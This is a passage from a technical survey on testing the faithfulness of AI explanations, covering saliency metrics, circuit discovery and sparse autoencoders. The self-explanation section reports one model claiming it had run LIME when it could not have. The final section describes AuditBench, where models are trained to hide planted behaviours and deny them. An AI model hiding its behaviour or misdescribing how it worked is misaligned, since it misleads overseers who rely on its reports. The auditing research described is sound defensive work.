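For small changes, infidelity ranks the exact weights first. For the large change, it gives the invented numbers a perfect score, because the contributions they imply, 100 and −99.5, happen to add up to the actual drop of 0.5. With this setting, infidelity only measures whether the contributions have the right sum. Testing the swapped weights alone would not have revealed this problem, so a metric needs to be tested against several kinds of wrong explanation.

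### Rankings that change from picture to picture

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrows its tests from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners reach the same results. Instead of comparing examiners, the study compared how the explanation methods ranked on different pictures. It used a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the methods were a gradient map, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition, DeepSHAP and an edge filter that ignores the network.

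Two of their metrics delete up to 100 of a picture's 1,024 pixels and average the drop in the predicted class's probability. One deletes the most important pixels first, so a high value is good, and the other deletes the least important first, so a low value is good. A third metric alters 100 pixels one at a time and correlates the drops with the attribution. To measure whether pictures agree on the ranking, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha,

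$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ measures how much the pictures' rankings differ and $D_e$ how much random rankings would differ. With 10,000 pictures, this is almost the same as the average Spearman correlation between two pictures' rankings.

Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for deleting the most important pixels first and filling them with the average colour. The edge filter, which nearly always ranked low, accounted for part of that. Without it the value was 0.37, and with random colours filling the pixels it was 0.13. The single-pixel metric never exceeded 0.18.

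These figures are a warning about single pictures more than about averages. If two pictures' rankings correlate at only 0.13, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychometrics predicts that average ranks over 100 pictures correlate with those over another 100 at

$$\frac{100\times0.13}{1+99\times0.13}\approx0.94.$$

The best method may also differ from picture to picture, and this lowers alpha just as noise in the metric does. A high alpha doesn't show that the rankings are correct, because a metric that put the methods in the same arbitrary order for every picture would have an alpha of 1.

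The effect of the settings is more damaging because it changes the averages too. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input did best if they were replaced with the average colour, and DeepSHAP did best if they were replaced with random colours. When the least important pixels were removed first, gradient times input came last. The best results on this faithfulness test came from deep Taylor decomposition and the edge filter, which doesn't use the network at all. Both methods give low scores to large plain areas, where filling in the average colour removes little information.

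The metrics also agreed poorly with each other. Across pictures, the two deletion metrics had correlations between 0.11 and 0.77, depending on the explanation method. If these use the raw scores, as they appear to, a positive correlation means the metrics tend to disagree, since a high score is good on one and bad on the other. A likely cause is that some predictions lose confidence whichever pixels one deletes, so the scores partly reflect the picture rather than the explanation.

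Tomsett and colleagues tested one network and presented their results as an example of what can go wrong. Later papers have adopted their approach, including *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) and *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024). *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) changes how the network is trained to make the rankings more consistent. The benchmark results then apply to the specially trained network, which may not be the one that needs explaining.

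### Small and large disturbances

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested ten metrics by disturbing either the picture or the network's weights. A minor disturbance leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the metric's scores and rankings should stay about the same. A disruptive one changes the class, and the scores should then get worse. For the weights, they multiplied each one by a random number with mean 1 and a spread of 0.001 for minor or 2 for disruptive changes. Their tool, MetaQuantus, combines four numbers between 0 and 1:

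$$\mathrm{MC}=\tfrac14\big[p_{\text{minor}}+(1-p_{\text{disruptive}})+r_{\text{minor}}+r_{\text{disruptive}}\big].$$

Each $p$ is the average p-value of a statistical test that compares the scores before and after the disturbance. $r_{\text{minor}}$ is the share of ranks that stay the same, and $r_{\text{disruptive}}$ is the share of scores that get worse.

On ImageNet, two faithfulness metrics scored very differently. Pixel-Flipping, a deletion test, scored 0.70. Faithfulness Correlation, which removes random groups of pixels and correlates the drops in the model's output with the summed attributions, scored 0.48, the lowest of all ten metrics. The pointing game shows why stable rankings are not enough. It kept 94% of its ranks after minor changes to the weights, but only 3% of its scores got worse after disruptive changes. Hedström and colleagues suspect that large objects are the cause,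 since even a poor heatmap can easily peak inside one.

However, the combined score is hard to interpret. If a disturbance has no systematic effect, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Most published values of $p_{\text{minor}}$ are close to 0.5, and at that value a metric that was ideal in every other respect would score only about 0.88.

More seriously, the disruption test can penalise a correct metric. MetaQuantus computes a new explanation for the scrambled network, and that network's exact weights describe it as exactly as the old weights described the old network. A perfect test of exactness would report zero error both times, so it would score zero on the two disruption terms and at most 0.5 overall. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric may not be valid, meaning it may not measure the intended property, but here a valid metric would also look unreliable.

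### Metrics on models with known explanations

A more direct test uses a model whose rules people can read. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on two sets of synthetic pictures, took each explanation from the tree itself and scored it with four faithfulness metrics. Since these explanations came from the model's own rules, a good metric should give them nearly perfect scores. One experiment kept off-distribution inputs rarer than usual to test whether they caused any failures. Shanklin and colleagues quote the study as concluding that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

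Even with a tree, though, an explanation can score badly without being wrong, as happened with the maximum function in an earlier section. Suppose a tree outputs "yes" if $x_1$ exceeds 0.5 and otherwise checks whether $x_2$ does. At $(1,1)$ the explanation $(1,0)$ describes the tree's path exactly, but a deletion test gives it the worst possible score, because the tree still outputs "yes" without $x_1$. The path a tree takes and the effect of removing a feature are different facts, so an explanation can be right about only one of them.

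A 2026 study, which included the shapes dataset of Domeniconi and colleagues, also tested whether worthless heatmaps could score well on metrics. One of these maps is 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. Average Drop multiplies the picture by the map. Here this only dims the picture, so the network usually still recognises the object and the map scores well.

An older metric, ADCC, was supposed to prevent such tricks. It takes the harmonic mean of three quantities: one minus Average Drop, one minus the map's average brightness, and coherency, which is the correlation between the map and a new map for the masked picture. But a program that returns the half-bright map for every picture has perfect coherency. If dimming costs no confidence, its score is

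$$\frac{3}{\frac11+\frac1{0.5}+\frac11}=0.75.$$

On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, the half-bright map scored about as well as real methods on both Average Drop and ADCC. It scored low, as it should, on ROAD, the deletion test that fills holes from the surrounding pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore replaced Average Drop with ROAD in ADCC and called the result ARCC. ARCC had the highest correlation with the reference answers on their shapes dataset and about the same correlation as ROAD on FunnyBirds.

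The lead on the shapes dataset may not carry over to other data. Compact maps score higher on ARCC, and the reference answers in that dataset are compact because the shapes are often small. If a network relied almost equally on every pixel, an exact map would be bright nearly everywhere and its ARCC would be close to zero.

### Forty-one families of metrics

Researchers can choose from many metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics in 362 publications into 41 groups, while earlier reviews had listed at most about 90 individual metrics. The reviews also differ in which properties they use to evaluate explanations. One uses three, another uses twelve, and the review by Dembinsky and colleagues uses seven, including fidelity, continuity, plausibility and parsimony.

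Some of this variety is useful, since a test of computing time cannot replace a test of faithfulness. But without a standard set of metrics, researchers can choose to report only those on which their new method wins. A method that is only as good as its rival has an even chance of winning on each metric, so with five independent metrics it wins on at least one 97% of the time. Metrics for the same property should be strongly correlated, which would lower this figure, but Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations, so it may not fall by much.

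### What a faithfulness criterion leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues offer an explanation for why the criteria differ. They describe each one by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal A_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big],$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $s$ is the model's score, $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ assesses one comparison, and $\mathcal A$ combines the assessments.

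To reconstruct infidelity, they draw a random change $I$ and compare $x$ with $x'=x-I$. An attribution $\phi$ predicts that the score changes by $\phi^\top(x-x')$, so the assessment is the squared error of that prediction with a minus sign:

$$\ell=-\big(s(x)-s(x')-\phi^\top(x-x')\big)^2.$$

Taking the mean over all changes gives infidelity with its sign reversed, so higher is better. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight criteria in this way, including these four:

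| Criterion | Altered input | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | $x$ minus a random change | The actual change is close to the predicted one | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | $x$ with a random group of features replaced | Larger drops go with larger summed attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | $x$ without the selected features | A large drop | One comparison |
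| Sufficiency | The selected features alone | A small drop | One comparison |

Their worked example has four features and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the two features that each attribution ranks highest.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
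|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion ranks a different attribution first, and the numbers contain no measurement error. The first attribution perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but the two features it ranks highest produce a score of only 1 on their own.

This is why Shanklin and colleagues call faithfulness incompletely specified. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour but does not determine what the explanation claims. They recommend handling disagreements between criteria by asking which one fits the use, based on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

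They apply this to a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which uses Shapley values relative to an approved applicant to select the reasons for refusing a loan. US regulations give as one example a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Applicants also need to know where their application fell short. Both points support using a reference profile close to the approval threshold, but the researchers' illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

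How to treat interactions is harder to settle, and Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds any alone, while a missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give 2 points to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payment and the inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting them one at a time would fix this case, but it would fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty.

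Their approach narrows the choice of criterion, but it may leave several defensible ones. Unless developers publish their choice before they know the results, they could pick whichever criterion favours their preferred method. A claim of local exactness leaves them much less choice, because the weights and bias must exactly reproduce the network's scores for every input in a stated region.

### Two theoretical limits

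Theory also rules out an attribution that suits every question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau and colleagues (journal version 2024), covers methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that the attribution of the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. The theorems also assume a rich class of possible models and a user who knows nothing else about the model.

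The one-feature networks $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=\min(3x,\,2-x)$ both rise from 0 at the baseline $x=0$ to 1 at the input $x=1$, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising $x$ slightly above 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. Someone who sees only the attribution has to predict the same effect for both networks, and is wrong about one of them. With more features, adding a term whose attribution is zero can change a model's behaviour near the input while, by linearity, leaving its attribution the same.

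Sarpong and Commey summarise this work as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. That claim is broader than the result, which is about complete and linear methods. The plain gradient is not complete, and it gives the correct answer to the question, with 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. Running each network at $x=1.01$ also gives the correct answer.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat common explanation methods as simple models fitted to the network over different neighbourhoods of the input. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if no simple model of the chosen kind matches the network everywhere, an explanation that fits well over one neighbourhood fits badly over some other one. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has a slope of 1 at $x=1$, which predicts the effect of small changes exactly. But replacing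 $x$ with −1 lowers the output by 1, while the slope predicts a drop of 2. A linear model with slope 1/2 predicts this drop correctly but is wrong for small changes.

This applies to metrics as well, because every perturbation metric has its own neighbourhood. Fixing the question and the set of changes beforehand avoids the problem, but averaging several metrics does not, since it mixes their neighbourhoods in arbitrary proportions. For example, if the question is how steeply $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ changes when $x$ moves slightly from 1, the answer is 1, and anyone can check it by running the function. Knowing more about the model also helps. With the exact weights of a ReLU network in a region, together with the region's bias and borders, one can answer every question about changes that stay inside it.

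### Asking a language model

A recent alternative is to have a language model rate explanations. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations of models for tabular data from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. GPT-5.4 gave ratings in four roles, from machine-learning developer to end user, which produced 17,252 sets of ratings.

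The reported correlation between some of the language model's ratings and those of 48 people is 0.693. It is based on 32 pairs of average ratings, one for each of eight qualities in four text explanations of a single customer-churn case. Much of the correlation may come from differences between the qualities. Across the whole study, the language model's average rating was 5.7 for clarity and 2.9 for actionability. If people also rate explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, the two sets of ratings will correlate even if neither distinguishes good explanations from bad ones.

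The correlations for individual qualities ranged from −0.89 for actionability to 1 for simplicity and transparency. The correlation for faithfulness was 0.8, but with only four explanations, two unrelated rankings have a one in six chance of correlating at 0.8 or higher. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these patterns exploratory.

Even a perfect correlation would not be evidence of exactness. The language model saw the prediction, some feature values, the type of model being explained and the name of the explanation method, but it could not run that model or read its weights. The human raters could not check the model's computation either. Neither could have detected a swap of two similar scores in an explanation. The type of explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings, with SHAP rated highest, so the ratings may partly reflect what the language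 model had learned about each method's reputation. For SHAP and LIME, the faithfulness ratings had a correlation of only −0.13 with a deletion test, which is an imperfect measure but does use the explained model's outputs.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues present their tool as a complement to human studies, and it could help find explanations that readers will struggle to understand. To judge exactness, a language model would need access to the network, so that it could change an input and compare the network's output with the explanation's prediction. That comparison would provide the evidence, and an ordinary program can make it.

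## Do these tests carry over to language models and internal mechanisms?

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Most are transformers, in which attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and blocks of ordinary hidden units, called MLPs, process each position separately. An attribution for such a model scores the words of a prompt much as it scores pixels in an image. Other explanations describe parts of the network. A circuit is a subnetwork that supposedly performs a particular task, such as working out which person a sentence refers to. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the model's internal activity into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once.

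Exact answers are harder to compute for language models. Attention is not piecewise linear, so there are no input regions where the model applies fixed weights, and an exact Shapley calculation for a 100-word prompt involves $2^{100}$ subsets of words. Circuits are meant to describe how the network produces its output, not only which inputs matter, so tests also need to check whether that description is correct.

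### Removing words from a prompt

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct a removal test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score $s_i$, between 0 and 1. If a word is not kept, the test sets its vector to zero. Let $D_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance between the model's original next-token probabilities and those after this change. $D_{\text{drop}}$ is the distance when each word stays with probability $1-s_i$ instead, and $D_0$ is the distance when every vector is zero. The soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness are

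$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\,D_0-D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{D_{\text{drop}}}{D_0},$$

and higher is better for both.

The flaw is that a method with higher scores on average keeps more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and DeepLIFT's scores kept 20. The random scores had a Soft-NS of 0.132, well above DeepLIFT's 0.087. Huang and Chan therefore raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

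$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $\pi$ is the same target for every method. For example, the scores $(0.81,\,0.25,\,0.09,\,0.01)$ keep 1.16 of four words on average, and $(0.9,\,0.5,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ keep 1.8. With $\pi=0.45$, the first list gets $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and becomes identical to the second, so the two explanations tie.

Huang and Chan tested nine sets of scores on two open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The five datasets contain film reviews, yes-no questions, questions about stories, and biographies. For six of the nine sets of scores, the table gives the area under the curve from $\pi = 0.05$ to $\pi = 0.95$, averaged over the datasets. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention.

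| Scores | Soft-NS, Llama | Soft-NS, Mistral | Soft-NC, Llama | Soft-NC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |

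Every method beats random scores on sufficiency, but on comprehensiveness the differences for Mistral are tiny. Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama comes from one dataset, the yes-no questions, where it scores 2.398 and DeepLIFT scores 2.228. Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM scores 0.550, DeepLIFT 0.552 and plain attention 0.567. A score above 1 means removing some words changed the output more than blanking the whole prompt did, so the blank prompt is a poor reference point for that dataset.

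Huang and Chan also point out that the methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ is above about 0.5. Either the models need most of the context to do the task, or the methods put the top words in the wrong order, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Explanations that the model writes itself

A language model can also be asked to explain its own prediction. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, where the task was to decide whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. They used ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1-8B on seven public datasets and three new synthetic ones. Each model had to return its decision, a score for each field or word, and a counterfactual, which is an edited pair of records that would reverse the decision.

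To measure stability, Teofili and colleagues kept the records and the model fixed and changed the prompt. One prompt only described the task, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third included ten worked examples. The Kendall correlation between the resulting rankings was often between 0 and 0.5 for Llama and Claude, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. The model's reasons could have changed too, since a different prompt is a different input, but someone who wants to know which field decided the match still gets an answer that depends on the prompt.

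The rankings of whole fields also had near-zero correlations with rankings based on the average score of each field's words. Averaging may explain part of this. If one model number in a twenty-word title decides the match, the title should get a high score as a field, but its average word score will be low.

The faithfulness test removed 10% to 90% of the highest-ranked features and computed the area under the curve of the model's F1 score, so lower is better. The models' own explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32. Two methods that query the model repeatedly, LEMON (a relative of LIME) and CERTA, scored below 0.1. These methods have an advantage because, like the test, they alter features and record the effect.

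The counterfactuals allow a more direct check, which is to submit the edited records and see whether the decision changes. When the models edited whole fields, the decision changed in 63% to 81% of cases. CERTA's counterfactuals always changed the decision, but this was nearly certain in advance because CERTA searches for edits that do so.

Teofili and colleagues then asked each model how it had computed its scores, collecting 20 answers per model. ChatGPT-5 usually answered that it had run LIME and gave the formulas, though in several answers it called the numbers placeholders. LIME requires running the model many times on altered inputs, which cannot be done within a single reply. Claude described a simple rule for comparing fields and added that it had not run LIME in full. Llama named different procedures for different records. Still, a hybrid method that used the scores to alter only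 the features the model ranked highly was about as faithful as LEMON and CERTA, and took as little as a tenth of the computation.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

The surest reference for explanations of a network's internal parts is a network built to run a known program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that produces transformer weights from programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations on individual positions into MLP blocks and operations that move information between positions into attention heads.

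One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", it first marks each "x", which gives 1, 0, 0, 1, and then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles it as follows:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations.
2. It lists the values that each operation can return.
3. It translates each operation into an MLP block or an attention head.
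4. It assigns these parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own separate directions in the vectors that pass between layers.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

In the compiled network, an MLP block computes the marks, and the next attention layer computes the fraction. The two remaining layers do nothing, so an explanation that gives either of them a role is wrong.

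Compiled networks are unlike trained ones, since most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a direction. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead trains networks to follow a known program. During training, the network processes one input, but the activity of one of its parts is swapped for the activity that part would have had on another input. If the part corresponds to a variable in the program, the network's output must match the program's output after the same swap. If the part corresponds to nothing in the program, the swap must leave the network's output unchanged. An earlier method had only the first requirement, and Gupta and colleagues found that it left parts outside the intended circuit still affecting the output.

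The collection contains 86 small transformers whose weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks. Their circuits are the ground truth for interventions that swap values between task inputs, but setting some parts outside the circuits to zero had an effect.

### How well do methods find circuits?

Gupta and colleagues tested several circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks, using AUC to score how well each method ranked the known circuit's connections above the rest. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter, did better (p ≈ 0.0004) than Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts to switch off. An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two. ACDC also beat edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies gradient times input to internal connections by multiplying the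 change in each connection's activity by a gradient. The test may be unfair to EAP, because the gradients in these networks were unusually small. A version of EAP that averages gradients over several steps, as Integrated Gradients does, was not significantly different from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that the two are equally good, but a test on 16 networks could easily miss a real difference.

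Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, extend the comparison to four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. One task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". Nobody knows the true circuits of these models, so the benchmark measures how well a circuit $\mathcal C$ reproduces the behaviour of the full network $\mathcal N$ when everything outside it takes its activity from another prompt:

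$$f(\mathcal C)=\frac{m(\mathcal C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the scores of two possible answers, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. With $\mathcal C_k$ for the circuit that contains a share $k$ of all connections, the two metrics are

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(\mathcal C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1\big|1-f(\mathcal C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

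A circuit that leaves out parts that hinder the task can have $f=1.2$. This raises CPR, where higher is better, but counts as an error of 0.2 in CMD. CMD therefore suits anyone who wants to describe the whole computation. The table compares CMD on the Mary-and-John task with the AUC on one InterpBench network trained for the same task.

| Method | AUC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
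|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact effect of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, average activity as replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, activity from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with averaged gradients, input version | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP with averaged gradients, activation version | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The method in the second row, which computes exactly what each connection does on its own, has the best score on GPT-2 but does worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and they note that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together. The ranking of the two plain versions of EAP also reverses. The version that replaces activity with activity from another prompt scores better on CMD, which makes the same replacement, but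 worse on the known circuit. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the network's actual circuit, though determining how weak would take more than one known circuit.

The benchmark also tests whether a method can locate a variable of a hypothetical algorithm in the model. In 17 + 25, for example, a 1 carries from the units to the tens, while in 30 + 47 nothing carries. If a method has correctly located the carry variable, copying those features from the second sum into the model while it computes the first should change its answer from 42 to 32. On Llama-3.1, distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directions for this purpose, produced the predicted answer in 65% of cases at its best layer. Selecting from the model's own neurons reached 58%, and selecting from sparse autoencoder features reached 55%. Across tasks, Mueller and colleagues found autoencoder features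 no better than neurons.

### Do autoencoders find the same features twice?

A sparse autoencoder approximates a vector $x$ of internal activity as a weighted sum of learned directions,

$$x\approx\sum_i f_i(x)\,a_i,$$

in which most of the weights $f_i(x)$ are zero. Each direction $a_i$ is a candidate feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts on which it is active. If the features belong to the language model, training the autoencoder again should recover them.

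Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize average similarity, first using the weights that detect each feature and then using the direction that represents it. A feature counted as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The autoencoders shared 42% of about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M and 30% of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. In each of nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features were found by none of the others. Many unshared features had clear meanings, so a single autoencoder evidently misses many meaningful features.

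Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They use the mean correlation coefficient, which averages the similarity over the best one-to-one matching $M$ of two sets of $n$ features:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac1n\max_M\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_j|}{\|a_i\|_2\,\|b_j\|_2}.$$

If one run produces the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and another produces $(0,2)$ and $(0.6,\,0.8)$, the best matching has similarities of 0.6 and 1, so the MCC is 0.8. Under Paulo and Belrose's threshold, only one of the two features would count as shared.

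Song and colleagues first checked the score on synthetic activity with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, had an MCC of 0.97 with the true features, and standard ones had 0.63. The score of 0.63 is little evidence that the standard autoencoders found the true features, because by a rough calculation 16 random directions in 8 dimensions would score about 0.6. Agreement between two runs closely followed agreement with the true features, so Song and colleagues use it where the true features are unknown. But when the autoencoder had 160 features for 80 true ones, it matched the true features at 0.95 while two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because each true feature had several acceptable versions.

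On real activations from Pythia-160M, TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 features scored 0.80 for agreement between runs, well above the score of less than 0.2 that random directions would get. Features active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens averaged 0.51, while the most frequent ones averaged 0.96. Rare features are therefore the least reliable, but someone looking for an unusual behaviour may need them.

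The threshold explains only part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's results, since 83% of the matched pairs in this experiment had a similarity above 0.58. Song and colleagues also used fewer features, which raised agreement in Paulo and Belrose's tests too, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders less stable than standard ones, whereas Song and colleagues found them more stable. Song and colleagues support their finding with a theorem that sparse features are unique, apart from order and scale, if the autoencoder perfectly reconstructs a sufficiently rich set of samples. For the small synthetic example, that set has 940,800 samples, but the experiment had only 50,000, so the theorem does not guarantee the agreement seen in practice.

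Autoencoders can also agree because they were initialized the same way. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, which probably explains why another study could match features between layers so well.

More recent tests use synthetic activity with known features planted in it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three kinds of autoencoder reproduced 67% to 73% of the variance of such activity but recovered almost none of its 3,200 features, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the features are right. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) makes the planted features more realistic by letting them correlate and form hierarchies. In it, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that one type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction without learning the features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses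 the same data to test the benchmarks, with a perfect autoencoder and three deliberately broken ones as controls.

### Several mechanisms for one network

Even a perfectly repeatable method may return only one of many explanations that pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three units, so it was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. There were on average 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways of mapping the algorithms onto the network, all of which passed every swap test.

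A single unit shows how this can happen. If a unit computes $x_1+x_2$ for inputs of 0 or 1, its value is 0, 1 or 2. Reading 1 and 2 as "true" makes it an OR gate, while reading only 2 as "true" makes it an AND gate. The counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. But some of the explanations describe different algorithms, and at most one of these can match the steps the network takes. Exact local weights do not have this problem, because they describe the function the network computes in a region, not the steps it takes to compute it.

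As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in models that have to use the same units for many tasks.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their own result. One is that an explanation only has to predict and control the network, so having several is harmless. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change a behaviour, but less so for an auditor who has to state how the network reached a decision. Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments several explanations were equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the model exchanges the two simplest explanations, so there is no basis for preferring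 either. Song and colleagues answer that high consistency is attainable in practice. That shows that one method can keep returning the same explanation, but other explanations could still be equally valid.

Results from toy networks may also not hold for large ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

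Flexible methods make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complex translation can always match a network's activity perfectly to an algorithm's variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition using the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, in which nonlinear translations substantially improved the scores for locating variables. Some of that improvement may come from the translation rather than the model, so a fair comparison would also apply the translation to an untrained network.

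Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how the choice of settings affects a claim that a company might file with a regulator. He ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small for the Mary-and-John task with 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. This is partly because the circuits differ in size, since a circuit with 10 connections can share at most 1% with one that has 1,000. The statements that Mahale derived from the circuits are clearer evidence of disagreement, as the most common one located the behaviour mainly in the early layers (41%) and the next most common in the late layers (28%). Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits.

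Changing some of these settings changes what is being explained, as changing the baseline does for attributions, so differing results need not be errors. The same is true of changing the prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that circuits change when researchers draw new examples and when they rephrase the prompts. A better estimator substantially reduces the variation from new examples. The variation from rephrasing remains because the model uses different circuits for different phrasings, so a correct explanation has to change with the phrasing.

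### Planted behaviours

In large language models, researchers can plant a behaviour more easily than a circuit. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models trained to have a hidden behaviour, many of them also trained not to admit it. An AI agent tries to discover each model's hidden behaviour with different tools, and its success rate measures how useful each tool is. The agent did best with tools that only send the model varied prompts and read its answers. Tools that inspect the model's internals sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent.

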